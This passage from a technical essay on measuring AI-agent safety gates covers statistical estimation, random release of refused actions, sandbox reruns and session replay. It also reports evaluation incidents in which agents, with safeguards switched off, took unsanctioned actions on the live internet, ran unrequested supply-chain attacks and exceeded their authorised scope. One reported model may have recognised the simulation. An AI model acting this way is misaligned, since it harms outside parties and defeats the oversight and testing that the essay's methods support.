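A small set of true outcomes can remove this error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed the general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. For a failure rate, the estimate is

(1/N) · Σ f(xᵢ) + (1/n) · Σ (Yⱼ − f(xⱼ))

Here f(x) is 1 if the model labels an action harmful and 0 if it doesn't. The first sum covers all N refused actions. The second covers a random sample of n of them whose true outcome Y the operator has checked, for instance by running them in a sandbox. Like the doubly robust estimator, the formula adds a correction to a prediction, but the operator chose the n cases at random and so knows their weights exactly.

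Suppose the shop obtains outcomes for 200 random refused actions. In a typical sample, the model flags 43 and 20 fail. The correction is (20 − 43)/200, or −11.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 21.5% − 11.5% = 10%, which matches the correct figure of 100 failures. The 200 outcomes alone would also have given 10%, so the model's labels help only if they make the estimate more precise.

| Evidence about the refused actions | Actions flagged | Standard error |
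|---|---|---|
| 200 outcomes, no labels | none | 1.9 points |
| 200 outcomes and a model that flags 80% of harmful actions and 15% of harmless ones | 215 | 2.4 points |
| 200 outcomes and a model that flags 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones | 113 | 1.0 points |

The weaker model's labels make the estimate less precise than it would be with no labels, because the model's 155 errors outnumber the 100 failures. The better model makes 23 errors, and its labels add about as much precision as 300 extra outcomes would. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) prevents the loss of precision by multiplying the labels by a weight estimated from the data. With the best weight, about 0.35 here, the standard error using the weaker model's labels falls to 1.7 points, slightly better than with no labels. Even with the better model, the 95% interval for the failure rate without review runs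 from about 1.8% to 2.2%, which includes the shop's limit.

The outcomes have to come from a random subset of the refused actions. Suppose the shop tests only those that don't touch the live database, because they are easy to copy into a sandbox. The correction then reflects the model's errors on those actions, but the formula also applies it to scripts that do touch the live database. Some actions can be more likely to be selected than others, as long as the operator knows the probabilities and weights the results accordingly. Jarmak recommends including more of the rare and high-stakes cases in a validation set, then reweighting them to their real frequencies.

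The second set of labels must also be more trustworthy than the first. If the shop uses a senior engineer's judgement for the 200 cases instead of real outcomes, the correction moves the estimate towards what the engineer would have said about all 1,000. That may be a large improvement, but any consistent mistake by the engineer remains in the estimate, and the standard error doesn't include it.

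### Dangerous actions among the approved ones

Outcomes can also be missing for approved actions if people investigate only the actions that look suspicious. For example, suppose a different gate flags 100 of 10,000 actions, and reviewers find that 60 of those 100 were dangerous. If nobody examines the other 9,900, the gate will appear to miss no dangerous actions, because the only known ones are the 60 it flagged.

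Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors give a definitive examination to most patients who test positive but few who test negative, so they rarely discover the illnesses that the test missed. Begg and Greenes (1983) showed how to correct for this in *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias*. The analyst estimates the disease rate among examined patients, separately for positive and negative tests, and applies each rate to everyone with that result. This works if the examined patients are typical of all patients with the same test result and recorded features.

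For the gate, someone has to review a random sample of the unflagged actions. Suppose a review of 500 of the 9,900 finds one dangerous action. The estimated number missed is 9,900 × 1/500, or about 20, and the miss rate, the share of truly dangerous actions that the gate lets through, is

20 / (60 + 20) = 25%

The estimate depends on a single finding, so it is very imprecise. The exact 95% interval for one finding in 500 is about 0.005% to 1.1%, which corresponds to between 0.5 and 110 missed actions and a miss rate between about 1% and 65%. Finding nothing would also have left the miss rate uncertain, because zero in 500 is compatible with as many as 59 missed actions (the one-sided 95% limit) and a miss rate of about 50%. If the operator instead reviewed 5,000 unflagged actions and found 10 dangerous ones, the estimate would still be 25%, but the interval would narrow to about 14% to 38%.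 A later section examines the miss rates published for Claude Code in the same way.

The operator could get more findings by concentrating the review on actions that scored just below the gate's threshold. But if 400 of the 500 reviews go to the 900 highest-scoring unflagged actions, only 100 are left for the other 9,000. Even if reviewers find no dangerous actions among those 100, the 9,000 could still contain about 265. Concentrating the review helps only if the gate's scores are good, and the review is partly meant to test that.

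Reviewer mistakes matter more here than for flagged actions. Even if the gate had missed nothing, a reviewer who wrongly calls one harmless action in 500 dangerous would be expected to produce the same single finding. A second person should therefore check each finding in detail. This check won't catch dangerous actions the reviewer overlooked, so it also helps to slip some known dangerous actions into the sample.

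### Correct results without the required checks

An approved action can break policy and still produce the right result. In an example from Rabinovich and colleagues, an airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking. A customer says they booked this morning, and the agent cancels without checking the booking date. The database ends up correct if the customer told the truth, but the same behaviour would have produced an unauthorised refund if the customer had lied.

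One study looked for what it calls near misses, sessions that reach the correct result without a required check, in six agents' work on 50 airline tasks, with four attempts at each. For each call that changes a booking, the study's program works out which facts the policy requires the agent to know. It then searches the earlier part of the session for a tool call that supplied them, ignoring anything the customer claimed. Among sessions in which the agent changed something, between 8% and 17% were near misses. Agents most often failed to confirm that a new flight was still available.

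An agent's ordinary failure rate was a poor predictor of its near-miss rate. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest share of failed sessions, at 23%, but had near misses in 14% of the sessions where it made changes. GPT-OSS-120B failed in 40% of sessions but had a lower near-miss rate, 8.6%. The study covers one benchmark with a small set of tools, and its detector depends on code that a model generated from the policy, so rates could be quite different in another deployment.

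Near misses don't count as failures under the shop's definition, which covers only data loss and unauthorised changes, but they do affect how reliable a forecast its 99 recorded failures can give. If the agent has been skipping checks, some of the approved actions were clean only because the customers were honest and the records were up to date. Similar actions could fail once the agent gets access to messier data or less honest users. The shop should count near misses separately, because adding them to the 99 would give a figure it can't compare with its 2% limit.

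## Running a random sample of refused cases

An operator who doesn't want to rely on labels can run some of the refused actions and see what happens. If the operator picks them at random, the results represent all the refusals, including those that reviewers made for unrecorded reasons. The reviewer who refused to restart the shared server knew that payments were in progress, but her knowledge doesn't affect whether the restart is picked for the sample.

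Suppose each refused action has a one in ten chance of running. Overlap holds because every refused action has some chance of running, and ignorability holds because the draw doesn't depend on the action. Each refused action that runs counts as ten, and this weight is exact because the operator chose the probability. The operator still has to assume that the action has the same effect as it would have had without the gate, and that somebody notices when it fails.

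### What 100 runs would show

The shop draws 100 of its 1,000 refused actions and runs them, and 12 fail. Scaled up, that makes 120 failures among the refusals, so the failure rate without review is

(99 + 120) / 10,000 = 2.19%

This corresponds to a risk multiplier of about 2.9. The 95% interval runs from about 1.6% to 2.8% if we treat the 10,000 proposals as the whole population. The worst-case bounds were 10 percentage points apart, so 100 runs have narrowed the range by nearly nine-tenths, but the interval still includes the 2% limit.

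The shop reaches its limit when 10.1% of refused actions fail. If the observed rate stayed at 12%, the shop would need enough runs, n, to bring the margin of error below the difference of 1.9 points:

1.96 · √(0.12 × 0.88 / n × (1,000 − n) / 999) < 0.019

The last fraction shrinks the error as the sample uses up the 1,000 refusals. The answer is about 530 runs.

That number applies only to the proposals already in the log. If they are a sample of what the agent will propose next year, the interval after 100 runs is about 1.5% to 2.9%. Running all 1,000 refused actions would narrow it only to about 1.9% to 2.5%, so the shop would also need a longer log to narrow it further. A longer log would now help because a fixed share of its refusals will have outcomes.

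### Releasing refused actions live

In a live release, the gate refuses an action but a random draw lets it run anyway. The log should store the gate's verdict, the probability of release and the result of the draw. The action runs with the real data, users and connected services, so nobody has to simulate its effect. But live release works only for new refusals. In June, the shop can't run an action the gate refused in March, because the database has changed and the agent's task is over.

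The sample should include only actions that are easy to undo, such as edits to a draft or deletions from a folder with a fresh backup. If the shop has to use the backup, it should still record a failure. Otherwise the agent will look safer than it would be in normal operation, where nobody would have made a backup first. Close supervision has a similar effect, since an engineer watching each released action may stop it before the damage is complete.

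Retries can raise a refused action's chance of running above the intended rate. If an agent proposes the same action ten times and each attempt has a one in ten chance, the action gets through at least once 65% of the time. The shop can prevent this by drawing once for each distinct action and keeping the result for the rest of the session.

Live failures also do real damage. At a failure rate of 12%, 100 live releases would cause about 12 failures, and the 530 needed for a decision would cause about 64, more than half of the 120 that the gate prevented.

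The experiment may harm people who didn't choose to run it. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023), which studies lenders that approve some rejected applicants at random, warns that a borrower may take the offer as a sign that they can repay, then default and lose access to later loans. Random approval also treats identical applicants differently, which may be lawful in lending but could violate the right to equal treatment in decisions about defendants. Both problems arise when a shop releases refunds or changes to customers' accounts, but not when it releases edits to its own test files.

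### Running refused actions in a sandbox

In a sandbox, the shop can restore a copy of its files and database as they stood at the time of the refusal, run the command, and compare the state before and after. This works for old refusals if someone saved the state, and no customer loses anything. The agent can't behave differently because of the test either, since ordinary software carries out a command that the agent has already written. (If the agent continues working afterwards, it may recognise the sandbox.)

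A sandbox can still give the wrong outcome. If the shop restarts a copy of the shared server, no payments are lost, because nobody is paying through the copy. An e-mail with the wrong price sent from the sandbox reaches no customers. A sandbox can also produce failures that wouldn't happen in the live system, for example when a script crashes halfway because the sandbox lacks a service that the live system has.

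A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, shows how many such differences there can be. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences, and two OpenAI models took control of its research systems in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no security staff or AI system to respond to an attack, no real users and no cloud identity services. A configuration error also gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The 100% success rate therefore applies to that network as built, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

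An operator can check a sandbox by rerunning approved actions whose real outcomes are on record. Suppose the shop reruns the 99 approved actions that failed, and 74 fail again, so the sandbox misses about a quarter of the failures. If it misses the same share among refused actions, 12 observed failures in 100 runs imply about 16 real ones, and the estimated failure rate without review rises from 2.19% to about 2.6%. The shop should also rerun some approved actions that went well, to see how often the sandbox produces false failures. Neither check is conclusive, since reviewers may have refused actions because of circumstances that the sandbox lacks.

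### Sampling where outcomes are least certain

The shop can reduce the number of runs by sampling some refused actions more heavily than others. Neyman (1934), in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method*, derived the best way to divide a sample among groups. If group h contains N_h actions and a share p_h of them would fail, its number of runs should be proportional to

N_h · √(p_h(1 − p_h))

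The square root is largest when half the actions in a group would fail. It is small when almost all or almost none would fail, and a few runs are then enough to estimate the group's failure rate.

The imperfect labels from a language model are useful for forming the groups. Suppose 120 of the 1,000 refused actions would fail, and the model flags 80% of these and 15% of the harmless ones.

| Group | Refused actions | Would fail | Runs needed |
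|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 228 | 96 (42%) | 161 |
| Not flagged | 772 | 24 (3%) | 191 |
| All | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 352 |

With this division, the shop would need about 350 runs to settle the decision instead of 530. If it sampled the same share of each group, it would need about 460. The model's mistakes increase the number of runs needed but don't bias the estimate, because the shop still knows how likely each group's cases were to be selected.

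The shop doesn't know the failure rates in advance, so it can use its first 100 runs to estimate them and then divide up the remaining runs accordingly. *Knowing When to Stop* applies a related idea to tests of language models, running more trials where the results are still uncertain and stopping where they are precise or stable. In nine validation settings, this cut 57% to 97% of the planned trials and led to equivalent overall conclusions. AISI has released the method as free software, described in its *Optimal stopping*. Operators shouldn't recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every run and stop once it excludes 2%, because repeated checking makes a false result more likely.

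Rare failures limit how much flagging can reduce the number of runs. With a better model, which flags 95% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, Neyman's formula gives a sample of about 120 runs. About 73 of them would come from the 868 unflagged actions, six of which would fail. There is a 59% chance that those 73 runs would include no failures, a result compatible with as many as 34 failures in the group. The formula assumes a sample large enough to measure the failure rate in each group, so the shop would need more than 120 runs.

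### Exempting the worst cases

Few operators would run a script that could erase the live database just because it was drawn at random. Suppose the shop exempts the 100 refused scripts of this kind and runs a random sample of 90 of the other 900 refused actions, and 9 fail. The estimate for the 900 is then 90 failures. The exempt scripts could add from 0 to 100 failures, so the failure rate without review is between 1.89% and 2.89%, or about 1.4% to 3.4% with sampling error.

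The range from exemptions is as wide as their share of all proposals, here 1%. More runs of other actions won't narrow it. If the shop ignored the exemption and applied the sampled rate of 10% to all 1,000 refusals, it would get 1.99%, just inside its limit. If 30 of the 100 scripts would really fail, the true rate is 2.19%. The bias is the exempt share times the difference between the two groups' failure rates:

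0.01 × (30% − 10%) = 0.2 percentage points

Before drawing the sample, an operator should fix a short list of exemptions for refused cases that are too dangerous to run, and report how many cases it covers. Sandbox runs can then supply the missing outcomes for these cases, if the sandbox reproduces what makes them dangerous.

Engineers may also exempt actions during the experiment. If they veto 20 of the 100 drawn actions and 8 of the other 80 fail, the failure rate among refused actions is between 8% and 28%, before accounting for sampling error. The overall rate is then between 1.79% and 3.79%. Replacing the vetoed actions with new draws would hide this problem, because the replacements would also be actions that engineers are willing to run.

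### Learning from one-sided feedback

Releasing some refused actions at random can improve the gate as well as measure the failure rate. *Apple Tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) studies the underlying problem. A learner accepts or rejects each apple, and finds out whether it is good only by accepting it. Like a gate retrained on its own log, the learner never discovers a wrong rejection unless it sometimes accepts an apple it expects to be bad.

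Here is a rough calculation of how much tasting is worthwhile. Suppose a gate wrongly refuses M kinds of harmless action, and stops refusing a kind as soon as one example runs cleanly. If the gate releases a share p of its T refusals, each mistake lasts for about 1/p refusals of that kind. At worst, all the releases do damage except those that correct a mistake. The total number of errors is then at most about

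M/p + pT

which is smallest when p = √(M/T). With ten mistaken kinds and 1,000 refusals, the best share is 10%, and the total is about 200 errors. If one damaging release counts as much as 100 needless refusals, the best share falls to 1%. The shop would then run only about ten refused actions, which is far too few to estimate the failure rate. An operator who wants to know the rate may therefore have to release more actions than the gate's own learning would justify.

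*Algorithmic Censoring* simulates what happens without such releases. A lender's model starts with training data that contains no good examples from one group of applicants, so it rejects them, gets no data on whether they would have repaid, and is retrained only on the applicants it approved. Retraining alone didn't end the exclusion in any of the simulations. In one of them, the lender approved 0.4% of the excluded group, compared with 65.5% in a system without the initial bias. Approving a random 1% of rejected applicants raised the group's approval rate to 14.9%. Giving a larger share of the random approvals to applicants with the lowest predicted chance of repayment raised it to 22.9%, but this also exposes those applicants to the most risk.

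In the same simulation, the lender's records made its model look better than it was. The model ranked a random good applicant above a random bad one 79.9% of the time among approved applicants, but only 67.9% of the time in an unbiased sample.

Releasing refused actions at random is a slow way to find small groups of wrongly refused ones. Suppose ten of the shop's 1,000 refused actions involve a payments tool that the gate wrongly treats as dangerous. A sample of 100 has about a 35% chance of including none of them. *Algorithmic Censoring* also tests an alternative called recourse, which tells rejected applicants what to change to be approved. A gate could tell an agent to make a backup and then propose the deletion again. This is safer than a random release and helps get work done, but it measures the failure rate of deletions with a backup rather than that of the deletions originally refused.

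When people must approve each release, an algorithm can take into account how they tend to decide. *SEL-BALD* (Gao, Yin and Saar-Tsechansky, 2024) builds on active learning, which requests outcomes for the cases expected to improve a model most. Existing methods usually assume that every request succeeds, but a doctor may decline a biopsy and an insurer may decline to investigate a claim. Considering a request takes time even if the answer is no, so the method counts the cost of examining a case separately from the cost of obtaining its outcome.

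The basic version multiplies the expected information from a case by e(x), the probability that a person agrees to obtain the outcome. If the shop's engineers never release scripts for the live database, asking them to release one wastes their time, however informative the result would be. Because e(x) is unknown at first, Gao and colleagues also give credit to cases that would help the model learn what people tend to decline. If people accept every kind of case equally often, the basic version selects the same cases as ordinary active learning.

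These requests can improve a classifier with fewer runs, but they don't form a fair sample of refusals. The method always picks the case with the highest score, so many cases have no chance of selection, and weighting can't correct for that. An operator who also wants a failure rate should set aside part of the budget for random draws.

### Waymo's simulated takeovers

Developers of self-driving cars faced the same problem earlier. When a trained human operator takes over from the software, nobody sees what the car would have done next. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) used simulation to predict whether a collision would have followed if the operator had not intervened.

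Waymo's data covers more than 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. It includes 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, or about 3 per million miles. Adding the 29 simulated ones brings the total to 47, or about 7.7 per million miles. The record of actual contacts therefore leaves out more than half of those Waymo would have expected without human takeovers.

The 29 simulated contacts depend on a model of how the car and other road users would have behaved, and Waymo was evaluating its own vehicles. An agent's operator can avoid some of this modelling by executing a refused command in a sandbox. But when the outcome depends on how people respond, as with an e-mail to a customer, the operator still has to model their behaviour.

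### AISI's tests with safeguards off

AISI has measured how often agents take unsanctioned actions when some of the usual protections are missing. In July 2026, it ran a hard cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. It left internet access open and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%). If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%.

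The runs weren't fully independent, because some agents found and reused material that earlier agents had left online. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger. The overall rate also depends on how often AISI ran each model. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%, interval about 10% to 36%), and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%, interval about 0.1% to 15%). The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs.

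These rates are for whole runs, and they come from selected models attempting one very difficult challenge with safeguards off. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

The incident also shows the risk of live release. The agents targeted real people and organisations outside the test, although AISI found no evidence that this caused harm. AISI's general security monitoring detected the activity only after it had begun. AISI now plans to restrict internet access more tightly and to monitor such tests as they run. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), uses 100 simulated scenarios in which software without internet access generates the responses to the agent's actions.

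AISI also used simulations to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release in September 2026, again without the cyber classifiers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that 29.2% of the model's runs included a complete, unrequested attack on software outside the test's scope, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Intervals can't be calculated from these percentages without the run counts. If the first two models had equal numbers of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 and 3 attacks. The intervals would then be about 17% to 44% and 1% to 17%, and chance alone would be unlikely to explain the difference.

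The scenarios drew on earlier incidents, so this kind of failure was already known to be possible in such situations. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. An operator with a working gate would have refused. The result is therefore closer to a failure rate without review than to one under review, but only for difficult security tasks. AISI set clearer limits on the permitted scope in some of the scenarios, and *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 4 of 49 runs under those instructions (8%, with an interval of about 2% to 20%). AISI thinks some of the behaviour may have occurred because the model recognised the simulation.

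OpenAI's own test, which gave the two models difficult or impossible tasks without the safeguards used in its products, ranked them the other way round. OpenAI says on its launch page for GPT-6 Astra that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

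Rates on a broader mix of tasks can be far lower. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags, or about 0.06%. The tests count different things as failures, so the figures aren't directly comparable. The shop couldn't use either 29.2% or 0.06% as the failure rate for its own 1,000 refused actions, because neither test sampled from them.

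## Replaying whole sessions and rerunning them from the point of refusal

Running a refused action in a sandbox shows what that action would have done, but not how the rest of the session would have gone. In the shop's session, the gate refused the agent's price script, so the agent ran it on a test copy and then deleted the invoices. If the script had run on the live database, the agent would have had no reason to use a test copy and might never have looked for disk space to free. A sandbox test could show that the script was harmless, but not whether the agent would have deleted the invoices without the gate.

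An operator who counts failures by session therefore needs to know how the rest of the session would have gone. After a refusal, the agent may stop, try again or try another approach, and each can lead to failures that the refused action would not have caused.

### What agents do after a refusal

Operators can partly choose how an agent responds to a refusal. *AC4A* (2026) describes an access-control system with settings in which the agent asks the user for the missing permission, suggests a way to do the task without the forbidden resource, or retries until the permission is in place. In an airline test session described in *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a booking, the agent's first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the gate refused its second. The agent told the customer about the refusal and transferred them to a human.

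The wording of the refusal matters too. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) ran five Qwen models on retail, airline and telecom tasks behind a gate that checks each call against a formal policy. One version of the gate told the agent only that the call had not run, while another also named the broken rule and gave a hint. With the hint, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered from 48 refusals instead of 34. Average task success was 70.9% with the hint, 68.9% without it and 72.7% with no gate. However, the largest model's success fell from 75.9% to 71.2% with the hint. Each task was run only once per version, so chance may explain some of these differences. Still, both versions enforced the same policy, so a session failure rate measured with one refusal message may not hold for another.

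*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the theoretical version of this problem. If blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, records of sessions without a gate may not be enough to determine how safe and useful the agent would be with one, because they don't show how it responds to being blocked.

### Replaying a log under a different gate

*AGENT-RISK*, a framework by Zhao and colleagues, identifies which sessions can be evaluated from the log alone and which need new evidence. The operator first writes down the proposed gate, how to count a stopped session, and the rule for accepting or rejecting the change. The operator then replays each session, using the log to compute what the new gate would have decided at each step without running anything, and stops at the first step where the old and new gates disagree.

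One of their examples is a four-step session in which a classifier scored the proposed actions 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The old gate ran all four, but the new one refuses anything above 0.94, so the gates first differ on the third action. Up to that refusal, the log reliably shows what would happen under the new gate. A stopping gate would end the session there. Under a retry gate, the agent would read a refusal that it never received in the logged session, so the logged fourth action doesn't show what the agent would do next.

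Replay sorts every session into one of three groups:

- **Agreeing:** the two gates make the same decision at every step, so the logged outcome stands.
- **Stopped:** the new gate ends the session at the first disagreement.
- **Continuing:** the gates disagree and the agent carries on.

The rate of harm under the new gate is the sum of three shares of all sessions:

P(harm) = P(harm, agreeing) + P(harm before the stop, stopped) + P(harm, continuing)

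As before, "harm" means a policy violation that the agent carried out. The log supplies the first term, and also the second if the operator counts only the harm before the stop in a stopped session. The operator can estimate the third term in three ways. They can use similar logged cases, if the log contains every situation the agent would face under the new gate. They can rerun sessions from the point of disagreement. Or they can assume the best and worst possible outcomes and accept a range, as with the worst-case bounds for single actions.

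The calculation assumes that only the gate changes, while the model, the tools and the users stay the same. It also assumes that the agent doesn't learn about the new gate before it acts. In one of the paper's experiments, announcing the gate in the prompt changed how often sessions were stopped. Replay works only for gates that always give the same answer to the same input, which rules out human reviewers.

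The log doesn't show what would have happened after a stop, so any value assigned to a stop is an assumption. In a set of 1,000 sessions, a stopping gate with a threshold of 0.94 would have ended 372 before any harm occurred. Replay gave a harm rate of 3.9%, assuming that none of the 372 led to harm later. But an employee might finish a stopped task by hand and make the same mistake. If that happened with probability p for each stopped session, the harm rate would be 3.9% + 37.2% × p, which exceeds 10% when p is above about 0.16.

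### Recording when the harm occurred

The log has to record when harm occurred, because a stop prevents only later harm, as in the example of the deleted invoices. In the four-step example, the new gate would prevent harm at the fourth step but not at the second.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much leaving out this field raises the upper limit on the estimated harm rate. From 300 sessions with the timing of harm recorded, they could show with 95% confidence that a stopping gate would keep the harm rate at or below 6.4%. Without the timing, they had to count 37 sessions as harmful instead of 12, because any harm in a stopped session might have happened before the stop, and the lowest limit they could support rose to 15.9%. On a separate log of 1,000 sessions, the limits were 5.1% with the timing and 11.1% without it. The longer log reduced sampling error in both limits but could not remove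 the gap between them.

They prove a general condition for what a log can omit. The log may give two sessions the same entry only if both sessions contribute the same amount to the agreeing and stopped terms of the formula, and to the share left open. An operator may be able to reconstruct some missing fields. The classifier's scores can be left out if rerunning the classifier always reproduces them, as it did for all 3,589 recomputed calls. The timing of harm can be left out if a fixed program can work it out from the logged calls. This was possible in an airline test, where the calls alone determined the state of the booking database.

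Replay's predictions for the stopping gate were close to the results of live tests. Replay predicted the 3.9% rate above, and the rate in 1,000 live sessions was 3.0%. For a stronger agent, replay predicted about 23%, and the live gate gave between 22.4% and 22.6%. In the airline test, replay predicted harm in 555 of 1,200 sessions, and harm occurred in 554 with the live gate. All three results were within the margin of 3 percentage points that the researchers had set in advance. That margin is wide when the whole rate is 3% or 4%, or when the gate changes the rate by only 5 points, as in the airline test.

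### Why a strict log cannot settle a looser gate

The asymmetry between tightening and loosening a gate also applies to whole sessions. A stricter gate that stops sessions only cuts the logged ones short, but a looser gate allows an action that the original gate refused, so the log doesn't show what the agent would have done next.

| Proposed change | Sessions that the log settles | Sessions left open |
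|---|---|---|
| Stricter gate that ends the session | all, if the log has the timing of harm and the operator has declared how to count a stop | none |
| Stricter gate that allows retries | those with no new refusal | those with a new refusal, unless it comes at the last step or the outcome is already certain |
| Looser gate | those in which it releases nothing | those in which it releases an action, unless the outcome is already certain |

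Zhao and colleagues use an extreme case to show how little information a strict gate's log can contain. The old gate blocks every proposal and the new one lets them all run. A proposal does damage if the agent's information is out of date, but the log doesn't record this. Whether the information is out of date for 10% of proposals or 90%, the old gate's log contains the same proposals, all refused, and no damage. The damage rate under the new gate would be 10% in the first case and 90% in the second.

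Refusals leave a larger share of sessions than of single actions without a known outcome. If the 10% of actions that the shop's gate refused were spread at random over 500 sessions of 20 actions, only 0.9^20, or about 12%, of the sessions would contain no refusal. The outcome without the gate would then be known for about 61 sessions and unknown for 439. If all the refusals fell in 100 sessions, it would be known for 400. In both cases, 90% of actions have outcomes, so an operator who plans to count by session should also report the share of sessions without a refusal.

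Long sessions make this worse for any gate that lets the agent continue. In 600 sessions of up to 40 steps, the share that matched a proposed retry gate fell from 77% after one step to 57% after 40. Over those steps, the log-only range for the retry gate's harm rate widened from 1.8%–3.0% to 4.3%–47.3%. For a gate that stopped the session instead, the estimate reached 4.3% after 15 steps and stayed there, apart from a few sessions with unknown outcomes.

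### Saving a session so that it can restart

A snapshot is a saved state of the environment and the agent from which a session can restart. To find the outcome of a continuing session, the operator restores the snapshot taken just before the gates disagree, applies the new gate's decision, and lets the agent continue. Zhao and colleagues call this targeted execution because it reruns only the sessions whose outcomes can't be determined from the log. *ExpGuard* (2026) uses a similar method to test how a corrupted memory affects an agent, restarting the agent just before it would reuse that memory.

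The snapshot has to include whatever the rest of the session depends on. Saving only the files is enough under the conditions in *TenonAgent* (2026): each action runs to completion as a fresh process, anything that must last is in designated folders, and the agent's conversation is stored outside the sandbox. If an earlier action started a background server or left a connection open, restoring the files won't bring it back. The system in *Planarian* (2026) therefore saves the running processes along with the file system.

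Saving and restoring a sandbox's state takes little time with suitable tools. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that two existing sandboxes based on virtual machines took 0.8 and 1.1 seconds to save a state and 0.6 and 0.4 seconds to restore it. A simpler method, which copied the files and then repeated the agent's earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds to restore a state. None of these methods saves anything outside the sandbox, such as a customer's mood or a supplier's stock, so sessions that depend on such things can't be restored exactly.

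An operator who hasn't chosen a threshold yet needs snapshots only before actions that score higher than all earlier ones, because a gate that refuses everything above a threshold can make its first refusal only at such an action. In the four-step example, a threshold between 0.20 and 0.97 gives a first refusal at the third action. No threshold gives one at the fourth, which scored 0.30, so the operator doesn't need a snapshot there. The operator can also skip steps where the outcome is already certain, for example because harm has occurred.

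### Two retry gates and 7,200 sessions

The main test of targeted execution used a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on command-line tasks in a sandbox. A fixed program checked for harm, defined as using the network, changing files or running destructive commands outside the permitted folders, or gaining extra privileges. A smaller model scored each proposed call. Zhao and colleagues logged 7,200 sessions in which every call ran, saving the sandbox before each step that scored above a low cut-off. They then evaluated two retry gates with different thresholds, each allowing the agent two retries.

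The high-threshold gate would have refused at least one action in 14% of the sessions, and the low-threshold gate in 41%. The researchers reran those sessions from the first refusal, finalized their predictions, and then compared them with live runs of each gate on the same tasks.

| Estimate of the harm rate | High-threshold gate | Low-threshold gate |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
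| Log and reruns | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Live sessions | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Ignore the gate and use the log as it is | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Treat every refusal as a stop | 24.5% | 10.0% |
| Delete the refused calls and keep the rest of the session | 31.1% | 19.0% |

The low-threshold gate shows how the formula works. It agreed with the log in 4,271 sessions, of which 387 included harm. In another 92, the first refusal came at the last permitted step, so the agent had no chance to continue, and 23 of these already included harm. The other 2,837 continued, and after the reruns 730 of them included harm. The estimate is

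(387 + 23 + 730) / 7,200 = 15.8%

About 310 of the 730 harmful sessions had gone wrong before the refusal. The other 420 or so went wrong afterwards, which is about one in six of the sessions that were still free of harm when the gate refused a call. Treating refusals as stops misses all of these. Ignoring the gate overcounts, because it includes harm that a refusal would have prevented. Deleting the refused calls comes closer, but it assumes that the refusal would not have changed what the agent did next.

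In an earlier test, a 14-billion-parameter model responded very differently to refusals. From the log alone, the harm rate could be anywhere between 2.3% and 42.2%. Reruns gave 2.9% and live sessions 3.0%, so fewer than 2% of the open sessions went wrong after a refusal. The gates and scoring methods also differed between the tests, so model size may not be the reason. Either way, an operator can't apply one agent's rate to another.

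### Deciding from the reruns

Zhao and colleagues decided in advance to approve a gate if they could show, with 95% confidence for each condition, that the harm rate was at most 25% and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. The log alone couldn't show whether either gate met these conditions. An agent that gave up after every refusal would produce the low end of the range, and one that always caused harm when it could would produce the high end. The log contains no refusals, so it can't rule out either response.

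Based on the reruns, the rule approved the low-threshold gate and rejected the high-threshold one, and the live sessions led to the same decisions. For the low-threshold gate, the reruns supported a harm rate of at most 16.6% and a success rate of at least 38.9%.

Treating refusals as stops would have reversed both decisions for an operator who relied on the estimates. It put the high-threshold gate's harm rate just under 25%, so the operator would have accepted that gate. It also counted every refused session as a failed task, which put success under the low-threshold gate at 33.4%, so the operator would have rejected that gate, the better of the two. Ignoring the gate would have led the operator to reject both. Deleting the refused calls gave the right decisions because neither of its errors was large enough to move an estimate across a limit.

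How many agent calls the reruns save depends on whether the operator already has a suitable log. The reruns used 31,706 calls, or 15% of the 204,875 in the full live test. A fairer comparison is with a live test just large enough to reach both decisions 90% of the time. The researchers later calculated that this would have taken 2,232 sessions per gate and about twice as many calls as the reruns. But recording the original log took another 102,779 calls, so an operator who had to create it for this purpose would have used more than twice as many calls as the smaller live test. But a live test in a working shop would expose real users to gates of unknown quality, which isn't a concern in a sandbox.

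### How imperfect restoration limits the reruns

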